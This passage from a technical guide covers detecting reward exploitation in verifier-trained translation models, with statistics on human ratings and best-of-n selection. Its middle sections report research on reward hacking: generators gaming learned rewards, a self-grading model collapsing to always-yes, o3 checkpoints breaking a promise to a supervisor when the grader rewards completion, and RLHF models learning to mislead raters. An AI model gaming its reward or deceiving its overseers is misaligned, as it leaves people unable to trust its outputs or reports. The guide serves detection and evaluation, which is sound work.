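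Prediction-powered inference applies the same correction using a model's predictions of the human ratings, for example from an LLM judge. In its basic form λ is 1, so poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than the ratings alone. Estimating λ from the data largely avoids this, because λ will be close to zero if the predictions are useless. The team can measure the correlation in its pilot study to decide whether the method is worthwhile.

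### 232 wins in 400 comparisons

Suppose the team follows this procedure with 400 different passages and 40 raters, who judge ten passages each. It asks for an overall preference and doesn't allow ties. The raters prefer the verifier-trained policy to the constant-reward policy in 232 comparisons, or 58%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{400}} = 0.025$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 63%, and *p* is about 0.001. Allowing for a correlation of 0.02 between the judgments of each rater would widen the interval by less than half a point at each end.

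This is good evidence that readers prefer the verifier-trained policy's translations. The 0.1-point difference in BLEU doesn't weaken it, because a gap that small is almost no help in predicting which system raters will prefer. The translations most likely improved in a way that BLEU doesn't measure, although raters can be misled too. Since the constant-reward policy had the same training without the verifier's judgments, the preference probably comes from those judgments. A run with shuffled rewards would be a stricter test.

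The improvement is modest, with the verifier-trained policy winning 16 more comparisons per hundred than it lost. Raters might have seen a clear improvement in 16% of passages and guessed in the rest, or they might have slightly preferred its translations in most passages. The answers about fluency and coherence, and the error marking, would help the team tell which. The team also needs the comparison with the base model before it can say that training improved the translations at all.

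The result applies only to the two policies that the raters compared, one trained with each reward, and another pair of runs might give a different win rate. Without buying more ratings, the team could train five policies with each reward and use 80 comparisons for each pair. Suppose the verifier-trained policies win 49, 44, 50, 42 and 47 of their 80 comparisons. The total is still 232, and an interval based on the spread of the five win rates again runs from about 53% to 63%. The team could then say that training with the verifier tends to produce translations that readers prefer to those from constant-reward training.

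## Telling a hidden improvement from an exploited reward

The verifier's average score rose from 0.61 to 0.74. The translation team's policy may now write better German, or it may have learned to produce text that the verifier overrates, which is reward exploitation.

Both can happen in the same training run. If a verifier's score *r* is the text's true quality *q*, on the same scale, plus an error *e*, then the change in the average score is

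$$\Delta r = \Delta q + \Delta e$$

The 0.13 rise in the verifier's score could be a 0.10 gain in quality plus a 0.03 increase in the verifier's error, or a 0.02 loss in quality plus a 0.15 increase in error. Training rewards the sum, so it favours whichever part is easier to raise. Raters preferred the policy in 232 of 400 comparisons, which is much better evidence of quality than the verifier's score. But if the verifier was trained on human ratings, raters may overrate the same things that it does.

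### Question generators that raised their rewards and got worse

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, documented an early case in detail. Their generator read a passage with a marked answer and wrote a question to fit that answer. They first trained it on human-written questions, then fine-tuned it with REINFORCE on combinations of three learned rewards:

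- A question-answering system tried to answer the generated question, and the reward was the overlap between its answer and the marked one.
- A language model measured how predictable the question's wording was. The measure was perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text.
- A discriminator estimated the probability that a person had written the question. In some runs it kept training alongside the generator.

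Three workers rated 300 generated questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance to the passage and answer. The table shows how much the three automatic scores changed from the original generator, and its last two columns show the average ratings.

| Rewards | Answering score | Perplexity | BLEU | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Answering and language model | +2.0 | −16.3 | −2.6 | 3.05 | 2.75 |
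| All three, with the discriminator still training | +1.3 | −6.2 | −2.4 | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Human-written questions | – | – | – | 4.67 | 4.72 |

Both fine-tuned generators improved on the scores they were trained on, but raters rated both lower. The discriminator also misclassified the third generator's output 10 percentage points more often.

The outputs show how this happened. One passage traced Methodist beliefs to the church's founders, and the marked answer was John and Charles Wesley. The original generator wrote a clumsy question about "which two methodist". The generator trained only on the language-model reward repeated "according to the writings of the church 's founders" in a loop, since each repetition is easy to predict. The generator trained only on the answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?". The word "anglicans" follows the Wesleys' names in the passage, so it was enough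 to lead the answering system to the answer.

The rewards had looked reasonable because they partly agreed with raters. The answering score correlated with relevance ratings at 0.439, and the language-model score with fluency ratings at 0.355. Most of that agreement came from bad questions, which usually got low scores. Among the better questions, the scores hardly separated good from very good. Reinforcement learning pushes a generator towards the highest scores, where these rewards were least informative. Hosking and Riedel suggested using the scores to filter or rerank questions instead.

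BLEU fell in every run from a starting score of 13.5. Hosking and Riedel attributed the fall to training that no longer kept the generator close to the reference questions. That explanation is plausible, but the ratings fell too. A drop of more than two points should therefore count as stronger evidence of harm than a rise of 0.4 does of improvement.

A scorer that was not part of the reward would have exposed one of the failures. When the answering score was the only reward, it rose by 3.9 points while perplexity worsened by 226. When both scores were in the reward, both improved, but raters still preferred the original generator. The lower ratings in the discriminator runs are harder to interpret. Hosking and Riedel thought the discriminator had failed to learn a useful distinction and had mainly added noise to training, so those ratings may not be a sign of exploitation.

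### How far a policy can move before quality falls

A learned reward can be useful for part of a training run and harmful later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where this change occurs. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

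They found that the gold score depends on *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the base model. For best-of-*n* selection and reinforcement learning respectively, the gain was

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score would rise if the small reward model's errors did not grow with distance, and β sets how quickly those errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own α and β. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite.

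Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks:

| Method | Peak | Distance at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | *d* = α/(2β) | Twice the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | *d* = exp(α/β − 1) | About 2.7 times the peak distance |

For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.00 when *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 outputs. The gain falls to 0.95 with 1,000 outputs and 0.66 with 60,000, while the small reward model's own score would keep rising throughout. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula to data up to *n* = 1,000 and correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

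They offer different explanations for the two coefficients. Even if a reward model's errors are pure random noise, some high scores are lucky, so part of the optimisation selects for luck. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the real share of any gain is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If the variances were equal, 0.065 of the translation team's 0.13 would be real improvement. Noise of this kind makes the gain smaller but never turns it into a loss.

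A loss must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues think it is mainly text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would learn to favour length. The policy could then write answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had observed over-long answers in other experiments with the same kind of prompts. They attribute β mostly to this effect and α partly to noise.

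Several of their findings matter to a team choosing how long to train:

- Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before quality fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.
- A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.
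- A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping the training early, though this result may depend on the training settings.
- Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory it grows roughly as

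$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the limit on KL divergence. Once *K* is larger than about log *M*, moving further from the base model only risks exploitation. More data raises the ceiling, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log *M* by only 1.4.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log *M* explained 99.0%, and √*M* explained 80.3%. The first two fit almost equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. They reweighted and selected outputs from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

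The same pattern appears in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so controlling length removes only one way of exploiting a reward.

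All of these gold judges are language models. Experiments with them can show that optimising against an imperfect copy of a judge eventually lowers the judge's own score, but not when people would start to dislike the text. The translation team can't estimate its own α and β from anyone else's curve, so it has to collect ratings at more than one stage of training.

### Verifiers that become more lenient

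So far the verifier has stayed fixed while the policy changed. Some systems save computation by using one model as both policy and verifier, but that model can then raise its reward by grading itself more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. For each prompt, another model had written a checklist of requirements. Command R7B wrote a response and judged whether it met each requirement. Its reward was the share of requirements it judged as met.

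The measured reward rose, but the score on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check exactly, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". The generator and the verifier shared weights, so an update could raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the verifier output "yes" more often.

Freezing the verifier closes that route but doesn't make a weak verifier useful. When a frozen copy of the initial model supplied the reward, the IFEval score ended at 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. A stronger external verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, raised it to 85.0%, and an exact rule-based checker raised it to 88.9%. Those two runs were longer, but the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B had already reached 84.0% at the step where the frozen copy showed no gain.

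Dash and colleagues stabilised self-verification by adding labelled examples to the verifier's training, taking several votes on each checklist item, and penalising approvals of responses that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% at 100 steps, a gain of about three points.

A team whose verifier changes during training can detect this kind of inflation by saving a few hundred outputs from the base model and scoring them again at each checkpoint. The outputs stay the same, so any rise in their average score comes from the verifier. The translation team's verifier was frozen, so growing leniency can't explain the rise to 0.74.

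### Policies that respond to information about the grader

A policy can also learn something more general than the flaws of one verifier. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

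| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, which suggests that reinforcement learning made the model's behaviour depend more on information about its grader. The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before this fine-tuning, so nearly all of its gap came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. A similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the documents covered harmless style choices, but its strength varied between evaluations.

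If a policy has learned only to exploit one verifier's errors, its advantage should shrink under a different verifier. But a policy that adapts to whatever grader it can identify from its prompt could score well under both. This is unlikely for a translation model that sees only source sentences. A team with a more capable model should make its test prompts look like ordinary requests and keep any mention of grading out of them.

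### Raters who approve more wrong answers

Human ratings are the usual way to settle whether a reward has been exploited, but raters can miss errors too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how often raters approved a model's answers with how often the answers were right. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model against a reward model built from human preferences.

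In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes and access to the story. In a programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and raters were not told which model had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
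|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. In the second row, raters ended up less accurate than if they had guessed at random between the two possible answers. Lack of effort does not explain this, because raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

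The programming result shows most clearly how a reward and its raters can share an error. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward correlated more strongly with raters' judgments (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49). After training, some wrong programs passed every test that a rater wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so raters depended more on their tests. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled raters far less often.

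The reading result has a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the training examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

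They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Changing the model also mattered. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The fault was milder in the programming experiment, where about 30% of problem descriptions were cut off.

In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that such truncation is common in practice and say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long documents. Their results are therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, but reasonable evidence about rewards computed without the information needed to judge the output.

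A translation verifier whose only input is the German text is a reward of this kind. It can't penalise a fluent sentence for meaning something different from the English, and neither can a rater who hasn't seen the English. The separate accuracy check by bilingual readers is therefore essential.

A long answer can mislead raters even if it contains no factual errors. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were long, assertive or flattering. People also tended to choose the longer response in the BLEU reward experiment. This doesn't show that they chose it for its length, because longer answers may contain more useful information. Headings, bullet points and bold type may also sway raters, so the simplest precaution is to show both responses as plain text unless formatting is part of the task.

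### LLM judges that prefer model-written text

LLM judges can favor model-written text. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from selected research papers. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 to write a replacement of similar length, then used both models as judges. When a judge only had to pick the better version, it chose the model's text over the published section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. When it scored both versions on a standard rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped produce, the model's text won every time.

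Li and colleagues found that the rubrics had become checklists of everything in the paper. A replacement section that restated the whole paper met more of the items than a human author's selective one. Length and position don't explain the result well, because the texts were about equally long and the pairwise judge saw them in both orders.

These percentages are error rates only if the published sections were better, which Li and colleagues assume from the quality of the papers. They then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until human text scored higher. On held-out papers, the average gap between human and model text moved from −4.2 to +2.76. This reversal shows how much the result of a comparison can depend on a rubric's wording, but it doesn't prove that the human sections were better, because they chose the instructions to make human text score higher.

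The judge matters as well as the rubric. On stories and Wikipedia articles, the weakest judge tested, Qwen3.5-27B, still ranked model text above human text with the improved rubrics, while the stronger judges did not. When Li and colleagues later trained a writer model with such rubrics, they used a different judge to evaluate it. For paper sections, they also scored it on rubrics not used in training. Both precautions reduce the risk of rewarding exploitation, but judges built in similar ways may still favor the same style.

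### Five checks

No single measurement can settle whether a reward has been exploited, because each judge has its own errors. The team should combine checks that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

| Check | Expected after a real improvement | Expected after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verifier | Its score rises roughly as predicted | Its score rises much less, or falls |
| Length-matched comparisons | Raters still prefer the policy | The preference shrinks or disappears |
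| Repetition and diversity counts | Close to the control policy's | More repeated phrases or stock openings |
| Ratings at several checkpoints | The preference grows or levels off | The preference falls while the verifier's score rises |
| Experts with time to verify | They agree with ordinary raters | They find errors that ordinary raters missed |

An independent verifier should learn from different ratings and start from a different pretrained model. Its score will usually rise less than the training verifier's even if nothing is wrong, because the two never agree perfectly. The team can estimate the expected rise from several base-model translations of each passage:

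$$\Delta s_2 \approx \rho\,\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\,\Delta s_1$$

Here Δ*s*₁ is the rise in the training verifier's score and Δ*s*₂ is the rise in the independent verifier's score. Among translations of the same passage, the two scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If both standard deviations are 0.20 and ρ is 0.6, a rise of 0.13 in the training verifier's score predicts a rise of about 0.08 in the independent verifier's.

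The prediction assumes that training only made high-scoring translations more common, as in the ideal policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty. If the second score rises by only 0.01, training has probably shifted the policy toward text on which the two verifiers disagree. The independent verifier could be wrong, so the team should read the translations with the largest disagreement. A rise of 0.08 makes exploitation less likely, but errors that both verifiers share would produce the same result.

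The team can measure repetition by dividing the number of different four-word sequences in an output by the total number of four-word sequences. If Hosking and Riedel's looping question had repeated its ten-token phrase five times, counting punctuation marks as tokens, it would contain 47 four-token sequences but only 10 different ones, a ratio of 21%. The team should also count common openings across outputs and compare several samples for the same sentence. Sharpening reduces variety even without exploitation, so the useful comparison is with a constant-reward policy at a similar KL divergence.

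To test for the peak that Gao and colleagues found, the team could save the policy when the verifier's average reaches 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, and have raters judge each checkpoint. Comparing an early checkpoint directly with the final one takes fewer ratings than comparing each with the base model, because the difference between two win rates is noisier than either one. If raters prefer the early checkpoint although the verifier scores it lower, the later training made the policy worse. The team should choose a checkpoint on one set of passages and report its win rate on another, since the best of several noisy results tends to be partly luck.

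Expert review is the slowest check but the hardest to fool. Two bilingual translators could each examine 60 passages with the English beside them and no time limit. Thirty should be chosen at random to estimate the overall error rate. The other thirty should be the passages where the verifier scores the policy furthest above the constant-reward policy, because exploitation should be most common there. The most informative count is how often ordinary raters preferred a translation in which the experts found a serious change of meaning.

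### Pairs of German translations with similar lengths

The translation team can start the length check with the ratings it already has. Suppose the two German versions differed in length by no more than 5% in 160 of its 400 comparisons. Raters preferred the verifier-trained policy to the constant-reward policy in 91 of these pairs, or 57%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 65%. They preferred it in 141 of the other 240 pairs, or 59%.

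The preference is almost as strong when the lengths match, so there is no sign that length produced it. But 160 pairs are too few to be sure. The interval just includes 50%, so the result is consistent with either a real gain or no preference between translations of equal length. Even if the true win rate were 58%, a sample this small would give a significant result only about half the time. To detect a 57% win rate with 80% power, the team would need about 400 length-matched pairs, or around 1,000 comparisons if two in five still match in length.

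The team can make better use of the existing ratings by adding length to its mixed-effects model:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta + \gamma s_{ij} + \delta\,\log\frac{L_i^{\text{ver}}}{L_i^{\text{con}}} + v_j$$

The new term contains the lengths of the two translations of passage *i*, from the verifier-trained and constant-reward policies. Its logarithm is zero when the lengths are equal, so β now measures the preference between translations of the same length. This uses all 400 comparisons instead of only the matched pairs, which may come from unusually short or simple passages. If β stays near 0.32, which corresponds to a 58% win rate, length explains little of the preference.

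If β falls towards zero, the extra length could still be an improvement. The longer translations may restore clauses that the other policy dropped, or they may only pad each sentence. The bilingual translators can tell which by checking whether the added German corresponds to anything in the English.

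## Using a verifier to choose among the base model's own outputs

The translation team can test its verifier with best-of-*n* selection, which requires no training. The base model produces 16 translations of each passage, and raters compare the one the verifier scores highest with one picked at random from the same 16. If raters prefer the highest-scoring translations, the verifier's scores help predict which translations readers will like. If they have no preference, the team has little reason to train against those scores.

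Reranking is a broader term for this kind of selection, and it can use candidates from any source, such as several different systems. Another method uses the verifier earlier, during beam search. The model generates several possible continuations, the verifier scores each one, and the model extends only the best few.

Checking text as it is generated can greatly reduce how much the generator has to produce. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, give a simple example. A generator writes *D* random binary digits, and the only acceptable output is all zeros. If the verifier sees only finished strings, the generator must produce about 2^*D* of them, which for 20 digits means some 21 million digits. A perfect verifier that checks each digit as it appears reduces the expected number of digits to 2*D*, or 40. The saving is much smaller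 for prose, because verifiers of prose are far from perfect and a weak opening sentence can still lead to a good paragraph.

### The expected gain from best-of-n

Three quantities determine how much selection improves quality. Suppose that, among the base model's outputs for one prompt, the verifier's score and the true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ. An output that scores *z* standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of ρσ*z* above average, where σ is the standard deviation of quality. The highest of *n* scores is on average *e_n* standard deviations above the mean, so

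$$\text{expected gain} = \rho \,\sigma\, e_n$$

The last column below gives the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the base model's ordinary outputs.

| *n* | *e_n* | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 |

Suppose a verifier's correlation with true quality is 0.3, and coherence varies among outputs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Choosing the best of 16 outputs raises coherence by 0.3 × 0.8 × 1.77, or about 0.42 points. Choosing the best of 1,000 raises it by 0.78 points but requires more than 60 times as much generation. Improving the verifier is usually more worthwhile than generating more outputs, since a correlation of 0.5 would raise coherence by 0.71 points with only 16 outputs.

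The formula also becomes too optimistic at large *n*, where the highest scores increasingly come from the verifier's errors, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The team has to measure the correlation among outputs for the same prompt. A verifier that gives low scores to hard passages and high scores to easy ones may correlate well with quality over a whole test set and still be useless for choosing between two translations of one passage. The team could have raters score four translations of each of 100 passages, subtract each passage's average from both the raters' and the verifier's scores, and correlate the differences. Random errors by raters lower the measured correlation and raise the measured spread by the same factor, so they don't affect the product ρσ.

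### Why fluency seldom moves

If fluency has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, using the same verifier to choose among the same 16 outputs raises it by about 0.11 points. The gain is small because the base model almost always writes natural sentences, so its outputs differ little in fluency.

A gain that small is also hard to detect. If rater error has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, a study needs about 90 texts per system to detect the coherence gain and about 560 to detect the fluency gain, according to the sample-size formula for scale ratings.

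Near the top of the scale, even 0.11 is too much to expect. The strong summarisers in *SummEval* averaged about 4.9 out of 5 for fluency, so neither a perfect verifier with unlimited samples nor further training could have added more than about 0.1. A team that fine-tunes a fluent base model should therefore expect a flat fluency score, which isn't evidence that the verifier is bad.

### The bar that training must clear

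The KL divergences in the table come from the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. To derive it, let *u* be the share of the base model's outputs that score below a given output. Best-of-*n* multiplies that output's probability by *nu*^(*n*−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the formula. It is exact if no two outputs tie and an upper bound if some do.

If the verifier's scores are normally distributed, a policy with a KL divergence of *K* from the base model can raise the average score by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. At the KL divergence of best-of-16, that limit is 1.92, and best-of-16 reaches 1.77. A perfectly trained policy could therefore gain only 8% more than best-of-16 at the same KL divergence. To do much better, training has to move the policy further from the base model, where the verifier is less reliable.

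The translation team's training raised the average verifier score from 0.61 to 0.74. If the scores for translations of one passage have a standard deviation of 0.20, using the verifier to choose the better of two base-model translations would raise the average to about 0.72 without any training. Choosing the best of three would raise it to about 0.78, which is higher than the trained policy's average.

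Raters should therefore compare the policy with best-of-three as well as with the base model. If raters find the policy and best-of-three equally good, the choice between them depends on cost. Best-of-three generates two extra translations per request, so a training run that cost as much as generating 10 million translations would pay for itself after about 5 million requests.

### RankGen

The most direct evidence that selection can improve coherence comes from Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *RANKGEN*. They trained a verifier with 1.2 billion parameters to judge whether a passage is the true continuation of an opening. It turns the opening and the continuation into vectors, and their dot product is the score. Training needed no human ratings, only documents and two kinds of wrong continuation:

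- Passages from elsewhere in the same document, which are well written and often on a related topic but don't follow from the opening.
- Continuations written by a language model, which are usually relevant but may repeat themselves or state things that aren't true.

For an opening with vector *p_i* and true continuation *c_i*, training raises

$$\frac{e^{p_i\cdot c_i}}{\sum_j e^{p_i\cdot c_j}+\sum_j e^{p_i\cdot g_j}}$$

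where the *c_j* are true continuations of openings from the same document, including the right one, and the *g_j* are machine-written. The first kind of wrong continuation is what makes this a test of coherence, because fluency can't give the answer away.

Language models of the time were poor at this test. Given an opening from Wikipedia, GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the true continuation than to another passage from the same article 63.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People chose correctly 91.0% of the time and RankGen 97.3%. So the verifier's scores contained information that the generator's own probabilities lacked.

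Krishna and colleagues used RankGen with four language models of 345 million to 11 billion parameters to continue openings from Wikipedia and old books. The baseline was nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9. They measured the results with MAUVE, an automatic metric of how closely a collection of machine-written texts resembles human writing.

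| Method | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 77.3 |
| Best of 20 by language-model probability | 65.2 |
| Best of 20 by word overlap with the opening | 79.7 |
| Best of 20 by RankGen | 83.4 |
| RankGen inside beam search | 85.0 |

Reranking with RankGen gained 6.1 points on average, while reranking by counting shared words, which needs no training, gained 2.4. RankGen's gains varied widely. With beam search, it raised GPT-2 XL's MAUVE score on Wikipedia from 75.0 to 89.4. For an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the collection of books it was continuing, the score went from 92.6 to 92.2. Selection didn't help there, presumably because the generator's outputs already had the qualities the verifier scores highly.

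English teachers and writers then compared RankGen's beam-search output with nucleus sampling on 200 openings. Three people judged each pair blind, and the majority preferred RankGen in 74.5% of pairs (95% interval about 68% to 81%). The share of individual judgments in RankGen's favour was slightly lower, at 69.8%, because a majority vote exaggerates a moderate preference.

When they preferred RankGen, 81% of their written reasons concerned the link between the opening and the continuation, mostly its relevance and flow. Better grammar accounted for 3.1%. The expected-gain formula predicts this pattern for a generator that writes good sentences but wanders off the subject.

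Raters in the experiment never compared RankGen with the word-overlap method, so we can't attribute all of the human preference to the trained verifier. Decoding took 5.9 seconds with the best settings, compared with 0.8 seconds for a single ordinary sample. Krishna and colleagues also warn that the findings may not apply to translation or summarisation, where far fewer outputs are acceptable. Having fewer acceptable outputs means a smaller σ in the formula.

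### Selection with current models

The generators in that experiment are now very old, and none had been trained to follow instructions. A current model's text rarely drifts from a 256-token opening, so a verifier of this kind would probably have much less to correct. RankGen's results provide some evidence for this. Raters preferred it in 81% of pairs with the smallest generator and 68% with an 11-billion-parameter one, although the two generators also had different training data.

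There appears to be no direct replication on current models. The closest work, *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), introduces a benchmark of 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models wrote most of the stories, and people wrote some. Four language models ranked most of the candidates, and people checked the results. Where the models disagreed strongly, people did the ranking.

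Picking at random would find the preferred story 25% of the time. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, found it 66.3% of the time, while several dedicated reward models did worse than chance. Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and it reached 75.0%. A specialised verifier can help much more with coherence than with fluency. Their model improved on GPT-4o's accuracy from 63.4% to 77.5% when the stories differed mainly in coherence, but only from 73.3% to 74.2% when they differed mainly in fluency.

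They also report that their model picks better stories in best-of-*n* selection. The benchmark result alone wouldn't establish that, because the benchmark's candidates come from different writers. Sixteen stories from one model are more alike and harder to choose among.

*PairReranker* (Jiang, Lin and Ren, 2022) tries to solve the problem of choosing among similar candidates. Its reranker reads the source and two candidates together and picks the better one. It makes one pass through the list, keeping the winner each time, so 30 candidates need 29 comparisons. On news summaries written by GPT-3, it raised ROUGE-1 from 37.96 to 40.41. Always choosing the candidate with the highest ROUGE would have given 45.46, so the reranker achieved about a third of the possible gain.

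The reranker was also trained to predict ROUGE, so the result shows that it can identify summaries that will score well. The available gain is probably overestimated too, because the candidate with the highest ROUGE may have scored best partly by happening to use the reference's words, and readers may see no difference. The translation team can get a better estimate by asking a bilingual translator to choose the best of 16. If readers barely prefer even the translator's choices to random ones, no verifier will help.

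### Gains that come from the search procedure

With plain best-of-*n*, random scores would select an ordinary sample, so any improvement must come from the verifier's scores. More complicated procedures can change the text even when the scores carry no information. Repeating the procedure with an uninformative verifier shows how much of the change comes from the procedure itself, as a control reward does for training runs.

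Botta and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, which wrote test cases for a short Python function. After each token, a small verifier estimated whether the text so far could still lead to a correct result. If the estimate was too low, the procedure erased the last few tokens and replaced them with the model's most probable ones, up to four times per output. The score was the share of the 800 requested test cases that were correct and distinct, averaged over five runs.

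| Verifier | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.714 | 0.011 |
| Random | 0.663 | 0.027 |
| None | 0.660 | 0.042 |

The erasing and rewriting added only 0.003, so nearly all of the measured gain came from the verifier's judgments. The results are less certain than they look, because the gap of 0.051 between the trained and random verifiers is about 1.7 times its standard error, and the trained verifier was the best of 14 versions. Each version read a different layer of CodeLlama, and the average of the 14 was 0.694.

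In another experiment, the procedure mattered far more. In *Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second model commented on each step while the first solved mathematics problems with diagrams. With 4-billion-parameter models, accuracy on one benchmark was 43.8% for the solver alone, 46.1% with an untrained commentator and 47.0% with a trained one. Adding the untrained commentator thus accounted for almost three-quarters of the gain. With 8-billion-parameter models, the untrained commentator lowered accuracy from 46.8% to 45.7%, and the trained one raised it to 47.2%. Comparing only the solver alone with the trained commentator would therefore overestimate the contribution of verifier training for the 4-billion-parameter models and underestimate it for the 8-billion-parameter models.

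### Whether training adds anything to the base model's range

Selection can only return outputs that the base model wrote. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training mostly has the same limit, at least when the reward is a program that checks answers. They think training makes the model more likely to give answers it could already give, whereas many people expect it to teach the model to write things it couldn't write before.

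Their test is pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

They chose this over best-of-*n* because a verifier might overlook a correct answer, and they wanted to know whether the model could produce one at all.

Training can improve a model's results at *k* = 1 and worsen them at large *k*. Suppose the base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

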